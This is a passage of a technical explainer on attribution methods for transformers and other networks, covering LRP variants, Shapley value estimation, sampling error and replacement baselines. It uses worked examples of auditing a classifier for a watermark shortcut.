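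AttnLRP can also be implemented with the detach command. The programmer writes each product as the sum of two equal halves and detaches one of them. Arras and colleagues found that this implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on two language models.

### A head with two tokens

We can compare the different treatments of attention on a head that takes two tokens as input, one for a patch of a dog's face and one for a patch with a watermark. Each query, key and value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short. We explain the head's output at the face token, whose query is 1.

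| Token | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Mark | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The mark's score is the natural logarithm of 3, so the softmax gives it three times the weight of the face. The mark therefore takes three quarters of the attention, but its value is 0, and the head outputs 2. If the head could not attend to the mark, it would output 8.

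The value-path rule gives the face 2 and the mark 0.

AttnLRP first divides the face's contribution of 2 equally between its value and its attention weight, giving each 1. The mark's contribution is zero, so its value and attention weight receive nothing at this step. The softmax rule then gives the face's score 0 × (1 − 1/4) = 0 and the mark's score 1.10 × (0 − 3/4) = −0.82. The query and the mark's key each receive half of the mark's score relevance, −0.41. The query belongs to the face token, so the face ends with 1 from its value and −0.41 from the query, a total of 0.59. The mark ends with −0.41.

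| Rule | Face | Mark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | −1.65 | −1.30 |
| Value path | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 0.59 | −0.41 | 0.18 |

Only the value-path rule conserves the output of 2, but it does not capture the mark's effect. AttnLRP gives the mark relevance of the correct sign but loses most of the total.

Adding the same constant to every attention score can change the sign of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns, but it does not change the output, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. With keys of −1.10 for the face and 0 for the mark, the attention weights and the output would be the same as before, and blocking the mark would still raise the output to 8. But AttnLRP would now give the face 0.18 and the mark 0. In effect, the rule compares each score with zero, so a mark whose score is already zero appears to do nothing.

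### The dispute over conservation

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) treat conservation as the test of a valid attribution. In their comparison, AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax retained 0.29 of the relevance, while the value-path rule retained 0.82. They therefore call AttnLRP a way of enhancing contrast and use the value-path rule in their own method, HiLRP.

The HiLRP paper also reports that AttnLRP's treatment localises objects better on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. Its main measure of localisation is the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. On 100 images, AttnLRP succeeded 78 times with ViT-B and HiLRP 70 times. With DeiT-B, a similar transformer trained differently, AttnLRP succeeded 84 times and HiLRP 90. Differences of six or eight images are too small to settle which method localises better. The benchmark is also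 the HiLRP paper's own, and its main criterion is the property HiLRP was designed to have.

Achtibat and colleagues claim that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. Arras and colleagues tested AttnLRP on a grammar task with about 28,000 sentences. A language model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and each sentence contained at least one distracting noun of the opposite number. They explained the difference between the logits of the two forms and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the verb's subject.

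| Model | Value path | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.208 | 0.260 | 0.040 |
| BERT-large | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.040 |
| GPT2-small | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.151 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.221 | 0.387 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.127 |

AttnLRP does better on the BERT and Llama models, and the value-path rule does better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Plain gradient times input scored 0.152 on GPT2-small, no better than random. The test depends on the assumption, plausible given the distracting nouns, that a model which chooses the right verb relies on the verb's subject. Two of Arras's colleagues, Lapuschkin and Samek, also worked on AttnLRP.

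Two other comparisons favour the value path. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* found that value-path relevance agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing one token at a time, and identified the softmax rule as a source of error. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a localisation score of 0.711 for a value-path rule on ViT-B/16, against 0.624 for ordinary gradients through the whole attention block. This comparison used ordinary gradients rather than AttnLRP, so it shows only that relevance through the queries and keys can make a map worse.

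Conservation is not enough reason to prefer the value-path rule either, because the rule conserves relevance by ignoring how a token affects the output through the attention weights. In an audit for watermarks, that omission could hide what the auditor is looking for, so it helps to compute relevance maps with and without the attention-weight path. If the watermark's score changes sign or size between the two maps, the watermark may be changing where the model attends, and the auditor can check this by editing the image.

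### Relevance that belongs to a position

Attention on its own has no information about the order of tokens, so transformers add a positional encoding. In the simplest kind, the network adds a vector for each position to the token's content vector before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers assigned no relevance to the positional encoding. They proved that a relevance map of the content alone then fails to conserve the total relevance.

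When a token's content and position are added together, LRP-ε divides the relevance between them in proportion to what each contributes to the sum. If one feature of a token is the sum of 3 from the content and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 8, the content receives 6 and the position 2. The program also stores the position's share separately.

Rotary encodings, which are common in language models, instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues give these rotations half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries and keys. This would not work with the value-path rule, which assigns no relevance to queries or keys.

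Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on images and text, and sometimes the positional scores alone beat earlier methods. Their positional maps of images cover more of the object and look less fragmented. The final map adds up only the positive scores, so its total may not equal the logit, even though the underlying rules conserve relevance.

Someone measuring the relevance of a region's content should keep the positional encoding's relevance separate from the pixels' relevance. The encoding for the bottom-right corner is the same whether that corner contains a watermark or plain grass, so adding the two together counts the relevance of the location as relevance of the watermark.

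### Windowed and hierarchical vision transformers

The original vision transformer keeps the same grid of patches throughout, and every patch can attend to every other. Many newer models change this design. Swin restricts attention to small windows, which it shifts between layers, and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product that takes less computation.

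Writing new rules for every such design would be slow. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead attaches LRP rules to the individual operations in the graph that a deep-learning library records during the forward pass. HiLRP takes a similar approach, sorting the operations of vision transformers into four types.

| Type of operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, merging patches | LRP-γ, usually with γ = 0.25 |
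| Product of two quantities that depend on the input | Attention weights times values | Hold one fixed and send all relevance through the other |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Hold the divisor or gate fixed |
| Rearrangement | Dividing into windows, shifting, joining vectors | Move each score back with its number |

The network merges patches with an ordinary linear layer. It joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one long vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix. LRP-γ divides the merged token's relevance among the entries of the long vector, and each entry's share goes back to the patch that entry came from. Each of the four rules conserves relevance, apart from biases and stabilisers, so any network built only from the operations they cover also does. Other operations, such as the recurrence in state-space models, need an additional rule.

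Relevance can also vanish because of a programming mistake. LRP software usually replaces the library's normalisation layers with versions that hold the divisor fixed, but the image-model library timm has its own versions of these layers, which the replacement can miss. One missed layer sets the total relevance to zero, and the program continues without an error. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation during the forward pass and stops if it finds one without a fixed divisor.

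### Maps that look right and add up wrongly

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with a version of AttnLRP that had no special rules for these newer designs. They ran both on 100 images and recorded the Pointing Game score and the sum of the map as a fraction of the logit.

| Model | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
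| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP's relevance totals were zero on four models and about three times too large on the fifth, but the highest pixel in its maps still usually fell on the object. On Swin-B, it did slightly better than HiLRP on this measure. A map can add up to zero and still have its highest pixel on the object, so a good-looking heatmap cannot show that the relevance in a region is a meaningful share of the logit.

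The localisation tests were also easy because most of the objects were large and near the centre. On two other measures of overlap with the object, a fixed bell-shaped blob in the middle of the picture beat every method being tested.

HiLRP's totals are far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the logit never reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues say that conservation is exact for tokens but only approximate for pixels, and they attribute the loss to LRP-γ in the first layers. This explanation seems incomplete, because their formula for the rule preserves the total except for a tiny stabiliser. They also acknowledge that on EfficientViT-B2 the total depends on γ, which the theory does not determine. Anyone who reports a region's share of such a map should therefore also state the map's total.

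Arras and colleagues suggest testing LRP software by setting all the model's biases to zero, which can help locate a loss of relevance. With the value-path rule, the scores of all the inputs should then add up to the altered model's logit. The sum must include the positional encodings and any extra learned tokens, such as the CLS token, which receive relevance but have no pixels. AttnLRP can fail this test even when the code is correct, because its softmax rule absorbs relevance.

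Nishankar and colleagues also examined Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of whether attributions predict the model's behaviour. It hides sets of pixels and correlates the resulting drop in the output with the total attribution score of the hidden pixels. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. They conclude that the measure cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones on these models, and prefer to judge methods by conservation and by agreement with sampled Shapley values.

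An average is better compared with its standard error than with the spread between images. With 100 images, the standard error would be about 0.023, so the largest averages may not be pure noise, but they are still too small to be much use for ranking methods.

They argue that modern vision transformers tolerate missing patches, so hiding an important region barely changes the logit. But for an auditor, an unchanged logit is also evidence that the output for that image does not rely on the hidden region, at least with that method of hiding it.

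### Why a token's relevance may come from elsewhere

A relevance map needs careful interpretation even when its scores add up to the right total, because each token gradually stops representing its own patch as attention mixes in information from other tokens. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) traces contributions between tokens within each layer of the language model BERT, and describes a shift from local relations in the early layers to integration across the whole sentence in the later ones.

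Suppose the last-layer token at a patch of grass contributes 10 to the class score, and 9 of that comes from the dog's face through attention in earlier layers, while 1 comes from the grass itself. A heatmap of the last layer's tokens puts all 10 on the grass. If LRP continues back to the pixels, it can assign 9 to the face. The position of a token in a late layer is therefore weak evidence about which content mattered.

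Multimodal models, which answer questions about images, often have this problem. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to add up the relevance of the image tokens and of the text tokens. They found that text held most of the relevance, especially when the model answered wrongly. Their backward pass covers the language model and stops at the image tokens. A separate image encoder has already mixed information across these tokens, so the total for one part of the image is less certain. The total for the whole image should be affected little, because every image token carries information from the image.

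Some background tokens store information about the whole picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that large, well-trained vision transformers produce a few tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). They could classify an image much more accurately from one of these tokens than from an ordinary one, but the large-norm tokens had lost information about their own patches. They think the network detects redundant patches and reuses them as storage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes such tokens in uniform background areas and traces them to a small set of neurons that produce the large values.

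A patch of empty sky can therefore receive a high score in a late layer because the network stored information about a bird there. Propagating the relevance back to the pixels may still leave some of it on the sky, because the neurons that write the large values respond partly to the sky token itself. That relevance reflects a real part of the computation, but it doesn't mean that blue sky is evidence for the class. If someone painted over the patch, the network might use another one for storage.

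Darcet and colleagues address this by adding learned tokens, called registers, where the network can store this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* achieves a similar effect in existing models without retraining them. Registers make maps of the patches cleaner, but not necessarily easier to interpret. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the image's overall representation may then draw on the registers instead of the patches, which makes that representation harder to trace to a location. Any relevance that ends on a register's learned starting vector is also missing from the pixel map.

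A large norm does not always indicate stored information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that some registers in image generators could be used to classify the image with an accuracy of about 0.9, while those with the largest norms gave only about 0.02. The usual definition of a large norm can also mislead. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition.

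To check whether a background region scores highly because its tokens store information from elsewhere, one can record the tokens' relevance at several depths. If the relevance is large in the last layers but shrinks toward the pixels, this suggests that the information came from elsewhere. If it stays large down to the pixels, the background itself may matter, and changing the background's content tests this more directly.

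## Computing Shapley values for images and text

Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so calculating them requires no rule for each type of layer and works the same way for a convolutional network and a transformer. But the exact calculation quickly requires too much computation as the number of features grows, so most algorithms approximate it. Some of the fastest algorithms, including two with SHAP in their names, can produce values that differ from the Shapley values even for a single neuron.

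### The formula and its axioms

In game theory, a group of players, called a coalition, earns a joint payoff. For a classifier, the players are parts of the input. The value function v gives each coalition S a payoff v(S), which is the value of the explained output when only the parts in S are present. In the worked examples below, absent parts are set to zero. Using a different baseline value gives different payoffs and therefore different scores.

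With d players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of the d! possible orders of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i joins S.

The neuron ReLU(2a − b) with a = b = 1 has two players and four coalitions.

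| Present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| a only | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| b only | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| Both | ReLU(1) = 1 |

If a joins first, it adds 2, and b then lowers the output by 1. If b joins first, it changes nothing, and a then adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b.

Lloyd Shapley derived the formula in 1953 from conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet. No other formula meets all four of these:

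- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with everything present minus the output with everything absent.
- Symmetry: two players receive the same score if adding either one to any coalition of the others has the same effect.
- Null player: a player that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the scores for each. The scores for "dog logit minus cat logit" are therefore the dog scores minus the cat scores.

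Under the null-player axiom, a patch that never changes the output receives a Shapley value of zero, but a patch can also receive zero if it changes the output every time it is added. For example, in an image split into two patches, a patch receives zero if it raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second.

### What Lundberg and Lee added

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), after other researchers had used Shapley values to explain models. They pointed out that six existing methods, including LRP, explain an output as a constant plus one score per feature. They proved that only Shapley values give scores of this form with three properties. The constant and the scores must add up to the output (local accuracy), and absent features must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's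 contribution to every set of other features rises or stays the same, its score must not fall (consistency).

This theorem, often cited as a reason to prefer SHAP, determines only how to divide a model's output among its features. Someone must first choose which features to use, which output to explain and what replaces absent features, and each choice changes the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's judgements. In one test, participants divided the credit for a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of 5 and −3. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. Yet removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. Deleting a feature can therefore raise the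 output even when its Shapley value is positive and the division of credit seems fair.

### Two SHAP methods that can miss the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP as a fast approximation for neural networks. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's activations on the input with those on a baseline. DeepSHAP works as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and store all the activations.
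2. For each component, such as a linear layer or an activation function, compute the Shapley values of its own inputs. Divide each value by the difference between that input and its baseline activation. The result, called a multiplier, is the credit per unit of difference.
3. Working backward from the output, multiply the multipliers along each path and add up the paths, as the chain rule does with gradients.
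4. Multiply each pixel's total multiplier by its difference from the baseline.

An activation function has only one input, so the rescale rule sets its multiplier to the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

In the example neuron, the weighted sum rises from 0 at the baseline to 1, with a contributing 2 and b contributing −1. The ReLU's output also rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. DeepSHAP therefore gives 2 to a and −1 to b, the same scores as LRP-0.

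GradientSHAP picks many random points on the straight line between the baseline and the input. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the input minus the baseline, then averages the results. For the neuron, every point has a = b = t, with t between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is t, so the ReLU is active and the gradients are 2 and −1. GradientSHAP also gives 2 and −1.

Neither method considers the case where b is present without a, in which the ReLU turns a sum of −1 into 0 and b has no effect. Each step of DeepSHAP uses the correct Shapley values for one component, but combining the steps treats the network as if it were linear, which Lundberg and Lee acknowledge is an approximation.

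A second function, a + ReLU(a − 2b), also outputs 0, 2, 0 and 1 for the four coalitions, so it has the same Shapley values.

| Function | Shapley values | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2a − b) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| a + ReLU(a − 2b) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

b's contribution to each coalition is the same in both functions, but its DeepSHAP score changes from −1 to 0. This violates consistency, one of the properties Lundberg and Lee used to argue for Shapley values. The two functions differ at values between 0 and 1, and someone may have good reasons to care about those values, but then the theorem no longer supports the scores.

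The main advantage of both methods is speed. DeepSHAP scores every pixel in one backward pass per baseline. Lundberg and Lee's component solutions cover linear layers, max pooling and activation functions with one input, but not the products in attention. GradientSHAP needs only gradients, so it runs on any differentiable model. Its scores should add up to the output minus the baseline output as the number of points grows, so a large gap means that it needs more points.

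Papers that report "SHAP values" should name the algorithm, because SHAP algorithms compute them differently. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that in the standard shap package, KernelSHAP evaluates coalitions, while DeepSHAP uses the network's gradient structure. Sarpong and Commey similarly group GradientSHAP with methods that depend on a reference point, and KernelSHAP with methods that depend on a value function.

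### Choosing the players

Anyone using a method that evaluates coalitions must decide what counts as one player. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and removing one rarely changes the output noticeably. Superpixels, connected areas of similar colour, follow the edges of objects and reduce the number of players to perhaps a few dozen. Vision transformers already divide such an image into 196 patches. In text, whole words are easier to interpret than the word pieces a language model processes.

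Even 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ coalitions, so an auditor can only estimate their Shapley values from a sample. The auditor can instead divide the photograph into six regions, such as the dog's face, its body, the watermark, the grass, the sky and everything else. Six regions have only 64 coalitions, so the auditor can run the model on all of them and compute exact Shapley values. The 64 outputs include the result of deleting each region on its own, so the auditor can also compare a region's Shapley value with the effect of deleting it.

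The choice of players affects the Shapley values as well as the amount of computation. Suppose a watermark covers two patches, and the model outputs 1 if the dog's face or either patch is visible, and 0 otherwise. If the face and the two patches are three separate players, each receives 1/3 by symmetry, so the patches together receive 2/3. If the whole watermark is one player, it and the face each receive 1/2. A region's Shapley value can therefore differ from the sum of its patches' values. Dividing a redundant cue into more pieces can increase its share, even though the model and the image are unchanged.

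Treating a region as one player makes sense when the question is about that region. But someone has to suspect the region in advance, and a single value for the whole region can't show which part of it matters. Patches are better for finding a shortcut that nobody thought of. An auditor can use patches to find a suspicious area and then compute exact Shapley values for a few regions.

### Removing patches from a transformer

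A convolutional filter needs a number at every position, so a convolutional network cannot leave out part of an image. Setting pixels to zero replaces the content, often with a sharp-edged black or grey square.

Because attention can process any number of tokens, a transformer can run on the remaining patches alone, each with its original positional encoding. The program can also keep all the tokens and mask the attention, which is easier when it processes many coalitions together. In every layer, it sets the attention scores of absent patches to a very large negative number before the softmax, so their weights become zero. If the classifier averages the final tokens, the program must also leave the absent ones out of the average. Setting a patch's pixels to zero has a different effect, because the patch still produces a token that the others can attend to.

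Masking the attention does not guarantee sensible outputs, since most networks were never trained on images with missing patches. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, deleted random patches and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. Most removal methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. With more missing, the predictions of networks without extra training began to diverge with every method. After Covert and colleagues trained the networks further on partial images, masking the attention and zeroing the patches worked about equally well.

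The extra training produces a second network, and the Shapley values explain that network's outputs. Covert and colleagues train it to predict the original network's average output given the visible patches. If most photos of dogs have a watermark, the mark alone helps the second network predict "dog", so the mark can receive credit even if the original network ignores it. An audit for shortcuts could then wrongly report that the original network uses the watermark.

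### Sampling orders and coalitions

Permutation sampling adds the players one at a time, as in the definition of the Shapley value, but averages each player's credits over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For 196 patches, one order takes 197 model runs, including one with no patches. The method is easy to program, its errors are easy to estimate, and a user can stop it at any time.

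Running each order in reverse as well can make the estimates more precise. In the neuron example, one order and its reverse give the exact values. The same is true for any number of players if they interact only in pairs, because each member of a pair comes first in one of the two orders.

KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by regression:

1. Run the model with everything present and with everything absent.
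2. Draw random coalitions and run the model on each.
3. Find the scores that best predict these outputs when the prediction for a coalition is the empty-input output plus the scores of the players present. Minimise the squared errors, but require the predictions to match both runs from the first step exactly.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression gives the Shapley values if it includes every coalition and weights it by

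(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. When sampling, the program can draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights. With 196 patches, it is then about 49 times as likely to draw a coalition of one patch as one of 98.

For the worked neuron, the coalitions "a only" and "b only" have equal weights. Scores of 2 for a and 0 for b would fit them exactly, but the scores must add up to 1. The best fit under this constraint lowers each score by 0.5, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 again.

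On two small decision-tree models, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates than an older sampling method with the same number of model runs. But the older method sampled separately for each feature, while the permutation sampling described above uses each sampled order to update all the players. The comparison therefore does not show that KernelSHAP is better than permutation sampling.

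### How many model runs a ranking needs

In permutation sampling, the standard error of a player's score is the standard deviation of its credits divided by the square root of the number of orders. In the neuron example, the credit for input a is either 2 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error after 100 random orders is 0.05. Halving it takes four times as many orders.

KernelSHAP originally provided no error estimates. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that its error comes almost entirely from random variation between runs rather than systematic bias, and that the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled. They therefore suggest computing separate estimates from small batches and using the spread between them to estimate the error. If a patch's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across batches of 1,000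 coalitions, an estimate from 20 batches combined should have a standard error of 0.02 × √(1/20), or about 0.0045.

They propose stopping when the largest standard error is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If this gap is 0.1 and the patch above has the largest error, the target is 0.001. Reaching it would take about 400,000 coalitions.

Covert and Lee also reduced the number of runs KernelSHAP needs by running the model on each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other players. The number fell by a factor of nine on average over four datasets, with factors ranging from about 2.5 to 14. The datasets were tables of features such as income and gene activity, so the saving for images may differ.

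Published sample counts for images and video are large and vary widely. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain pictures of handwritten digits. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 to converge for vision transformers with 196 patches. Ranking the patches may require even more samples, because convergence to within 1% of the range of scores does not separate patches with nearly equal scores. If two patches score 0.030 and 0.028 with independent standard errors of 0.001, the standard error of their difference is 0.0014. The difference of 0.002 is only 1.4 times that standard error, so another run could reverse their order.

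Checking that the scores add up to the right total does not reveal sampling error. KernelSHAP forces the scores to add up correctly, and in permutation sampling the changes along each order sum to the right total, so even a very noisy map passes the check. A better test is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and compare the rankings. For a region made up of several patches, the spread across repeats should be measured on the sum of the patch scores, because the errors of individual patches are not independent.

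### Splitting the image step by step

Hierarchical partitioning reduces the computation by grouping neighbouring players. The program first divides the image into two halves and computes their Shapley values as if they were the only players. It then splits each half in two and divides that half's credit between the parts, averaging over runs with the other half present and absent. It repeats this until the parts are small squares. In text, it can split sentences into clauses and clauses into words.

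In a balanced tree, each level has twice as many parts as the one above, and the program must test each part against twice as many combinations of the other groups. The number of runs therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of players, instead of doubling with each additional player. The program can also stop splitting parts that have little effect, which makes the method practical for large images and long texts.

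The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values in which the members of a group always join together. They depend on where the program makes its cuts. In the earlier example with a face and two watermark patches, if the first cut separates the face from the mark, the face receives 1/2 and each mark patch 1/4. If the first cut instead leaves the face with one of the mark patches, those two receive 1/4 each and the other patch receives 1/2. An auditor can avoid this problem by making the region of interest one side of the first cut, or at least check whether a different set of cuts changes the region's score.

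### Training a network to estimate the values

Covert and colleagues' method, ViT Shapley, trains a second vision transformer (the explainer) to score every patch of an image for each class. Training does not require known Shapley values. The program draws random coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, uses the explainer's scores to predict the classifier's output for each, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared errors. If the explainer's scores do not add up to the required total, the program spreads the difference evenly over the patches.

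Once trained, the explainer scores a new image in a single forward pass. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs per image to match the explainer's accuracy. Training on two graphics cards took about 19 hours for 9,469 photographs and 60 hours for a larger set of X-rays.

With their settings, training the explainer takes about 30 million classifier runs, because it processes each photograph 100 times with 32 coalitions each time. KernelSHAP would use as many runs on about 300 images, at 100,000 runs per image. Training is therefore worthwhile for explaining thousands of images, but not for examining a few suspicious ones.

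The error on an individual image is hard to know. Covert and colleagues proved that the training loss bounds the average error, but the bound depends on the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown. The explainer may also be less reliable on images unlike its training data, including those an auditor has edited by pasting in a logo. It is safer to check a few of these against KernelSHAP.

### Frames and words as players in video models

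Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used Shapley values to measure how much models depend on the video when answering multiple-choice questions about it. They tested six open models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each video frame was one player, as was each word, number or punctuation mark in the question and the answer options. They set the pixels of absent frames to zero and replaced absent words with blank space. The output was the logit of the correct answer.

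They measured each source's contribution by summing the absolute Shapley values of its players and dividing by the total for all players. They also removed the video, the question or the answers entirely and recorded the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a benchmark of three-minute first-person videos. Each cell lists the values for the video, the question and the answers, in that order.

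| Model | Accuracy | Share of absolute Shapley values | Change in accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.56 | 0.11, 0.18, 0.71 | −0.18, +0.02, −0.34 |
| LLaVA-Video | 0.72 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | −0.26, +0.04, −0.58 |
| LongVA | 0.48 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.75 | −0.10, −0.06, −0.30 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.70 | 0.30, 0.14, 0.56 | −0.26, −0.06, −0.48 |

The answer options rank highest on both measures. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models depend heavily on text and that the task is largely a matter of ruling out wrong options. When they added more wrong options, the answers contributed less, and the video and the question contributed more.

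The measures differ on the video and the question. For LLaVA-Video, the two have equal shares, but removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the question did not lower it. With only 50 questions, small changes in accuracy mean little, but this gap amounts to 15 questions. Pollard and Wray also calculate each source's share from the average contribution per player instead of the total. This raises the video's share from 0.11 to 0.30 for VideoLLaMA2, which receives 16 frames, and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.14 for VideoLLaMA3, which receives 180. Many of those 180 frames are similar, so each can have little effect even if the video as a whole matters.

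Sampling error could also affect the results. Pollard and Wray used 5,000 coalitions for every model, after comparing different numbers with a run of 10,000 on one long question for one model, which receives only 10 frames. VideoLLaMA3 has more than 300 players on a typical EgoSchema question, so 5,000 runs would cover only about 16 complete orders in permutation sampling. Adding up absolute values also makes noise look like contribution. If 180 frames had no effect and each score had a standard error of 0.01, their absolute values would still add up to about 1.4, on a scale where the largest single score is 1. This noise could account for part of the video's larger share in VideoLLaMA3.

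Noise might also explain some puzzling results for individual frames. Pollard and Wray found that nearly identical frames could receive very different scores, although the symmetry axiom implies similar scores if the frames' position in the video makes no difference. They also asked Google's Gemini model to rank the frames by importance, and its rankings barely correlated with the Shapley rankings. They take this as a sign that the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but Shapley rankings that were mostly sampling error would also barely correlate with Gemini's.

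To compare only the video, the question and the answers, one could make each a single player. There would then be eight coalitions per question instead of 5,000, and the Shapley values would be exact. Pollard and Wray had already run five of the eight to measure the changes in accuracy.

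## Choosing what stands in for a removed feature

A program that computes Shapley values for an image usually "removes" a feature by replacing it with something else, such as a black square or newly generated grass. The choice of replacement can change the size and even the sign of the scores for the same model and image.

### What each replacement asks of the model

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, with a white logo in one corner. The software could remove the logo in at least five ways.

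| Replacement | What the logo is compared with | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Black or the average colour | A plain patch | Flat patches with sharp edges |
| Blur | A smear of the logo's own colours | Photographs that are out of focus in one place |
| The same corner of other photographs (marginal removal) | Whatever usually fills that corner | Corners that clash with the rest, such as sea beside a lawn |
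| Content that is likely given the visible parts (conditional removal) | What the visible parts already suggest | Few, if the model of likely content is good |
| One generated patch of grass (inpainting) | The same photograph without a logo | Faint traces left by the generator |

A plain colour is the simplest choice, but content that already has that colour gets no credit. This matters in medicine. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a collapsed lung, which can show up on an X-ray as a dark area. Replacing that area with black hardly changes it, so the attribution map leaves out the sign of disease. Blur has a similar weakness with large objects, because it removes fine detail but keeps the overall shape.

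Marginal removal needs many model runs because it averages over many other photographs for every coalition. Conditional removal also needs a second model that predicts the hidden content. If most photographs of this kind carry a logo, that model may draw the logo again.

Replacement words in a text can themselves influence the model's prediction. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In one sampled comparison, the probability of "negative" was 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". The word "plot" therefore received a score of −0.48, largely because "practice" pushed the model towards "negative". Lu recommends replacements that carry no information about the label, and gives more weight to those that leave the model uncertain.

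Before using any replacement, it helps to run the model on an input with every feature replaced. If the dog logit is 5 for the photograph and 3 for a plain grey image, the map divides up only the 2-point difference.

### A feature with an exact copy

A small model shows how marginal and conditional removal differ. It outputs f = a and never reads b. In the data, however, b is always an exact copy of a, and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the input a = b = 1, the value functions are:

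| Present | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a only | 1 | 1 |
| b only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only when b is present alone. Marginal removal then draws a at random, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional removal draws a only from cases where b is 1, and in those cases a is also 1.

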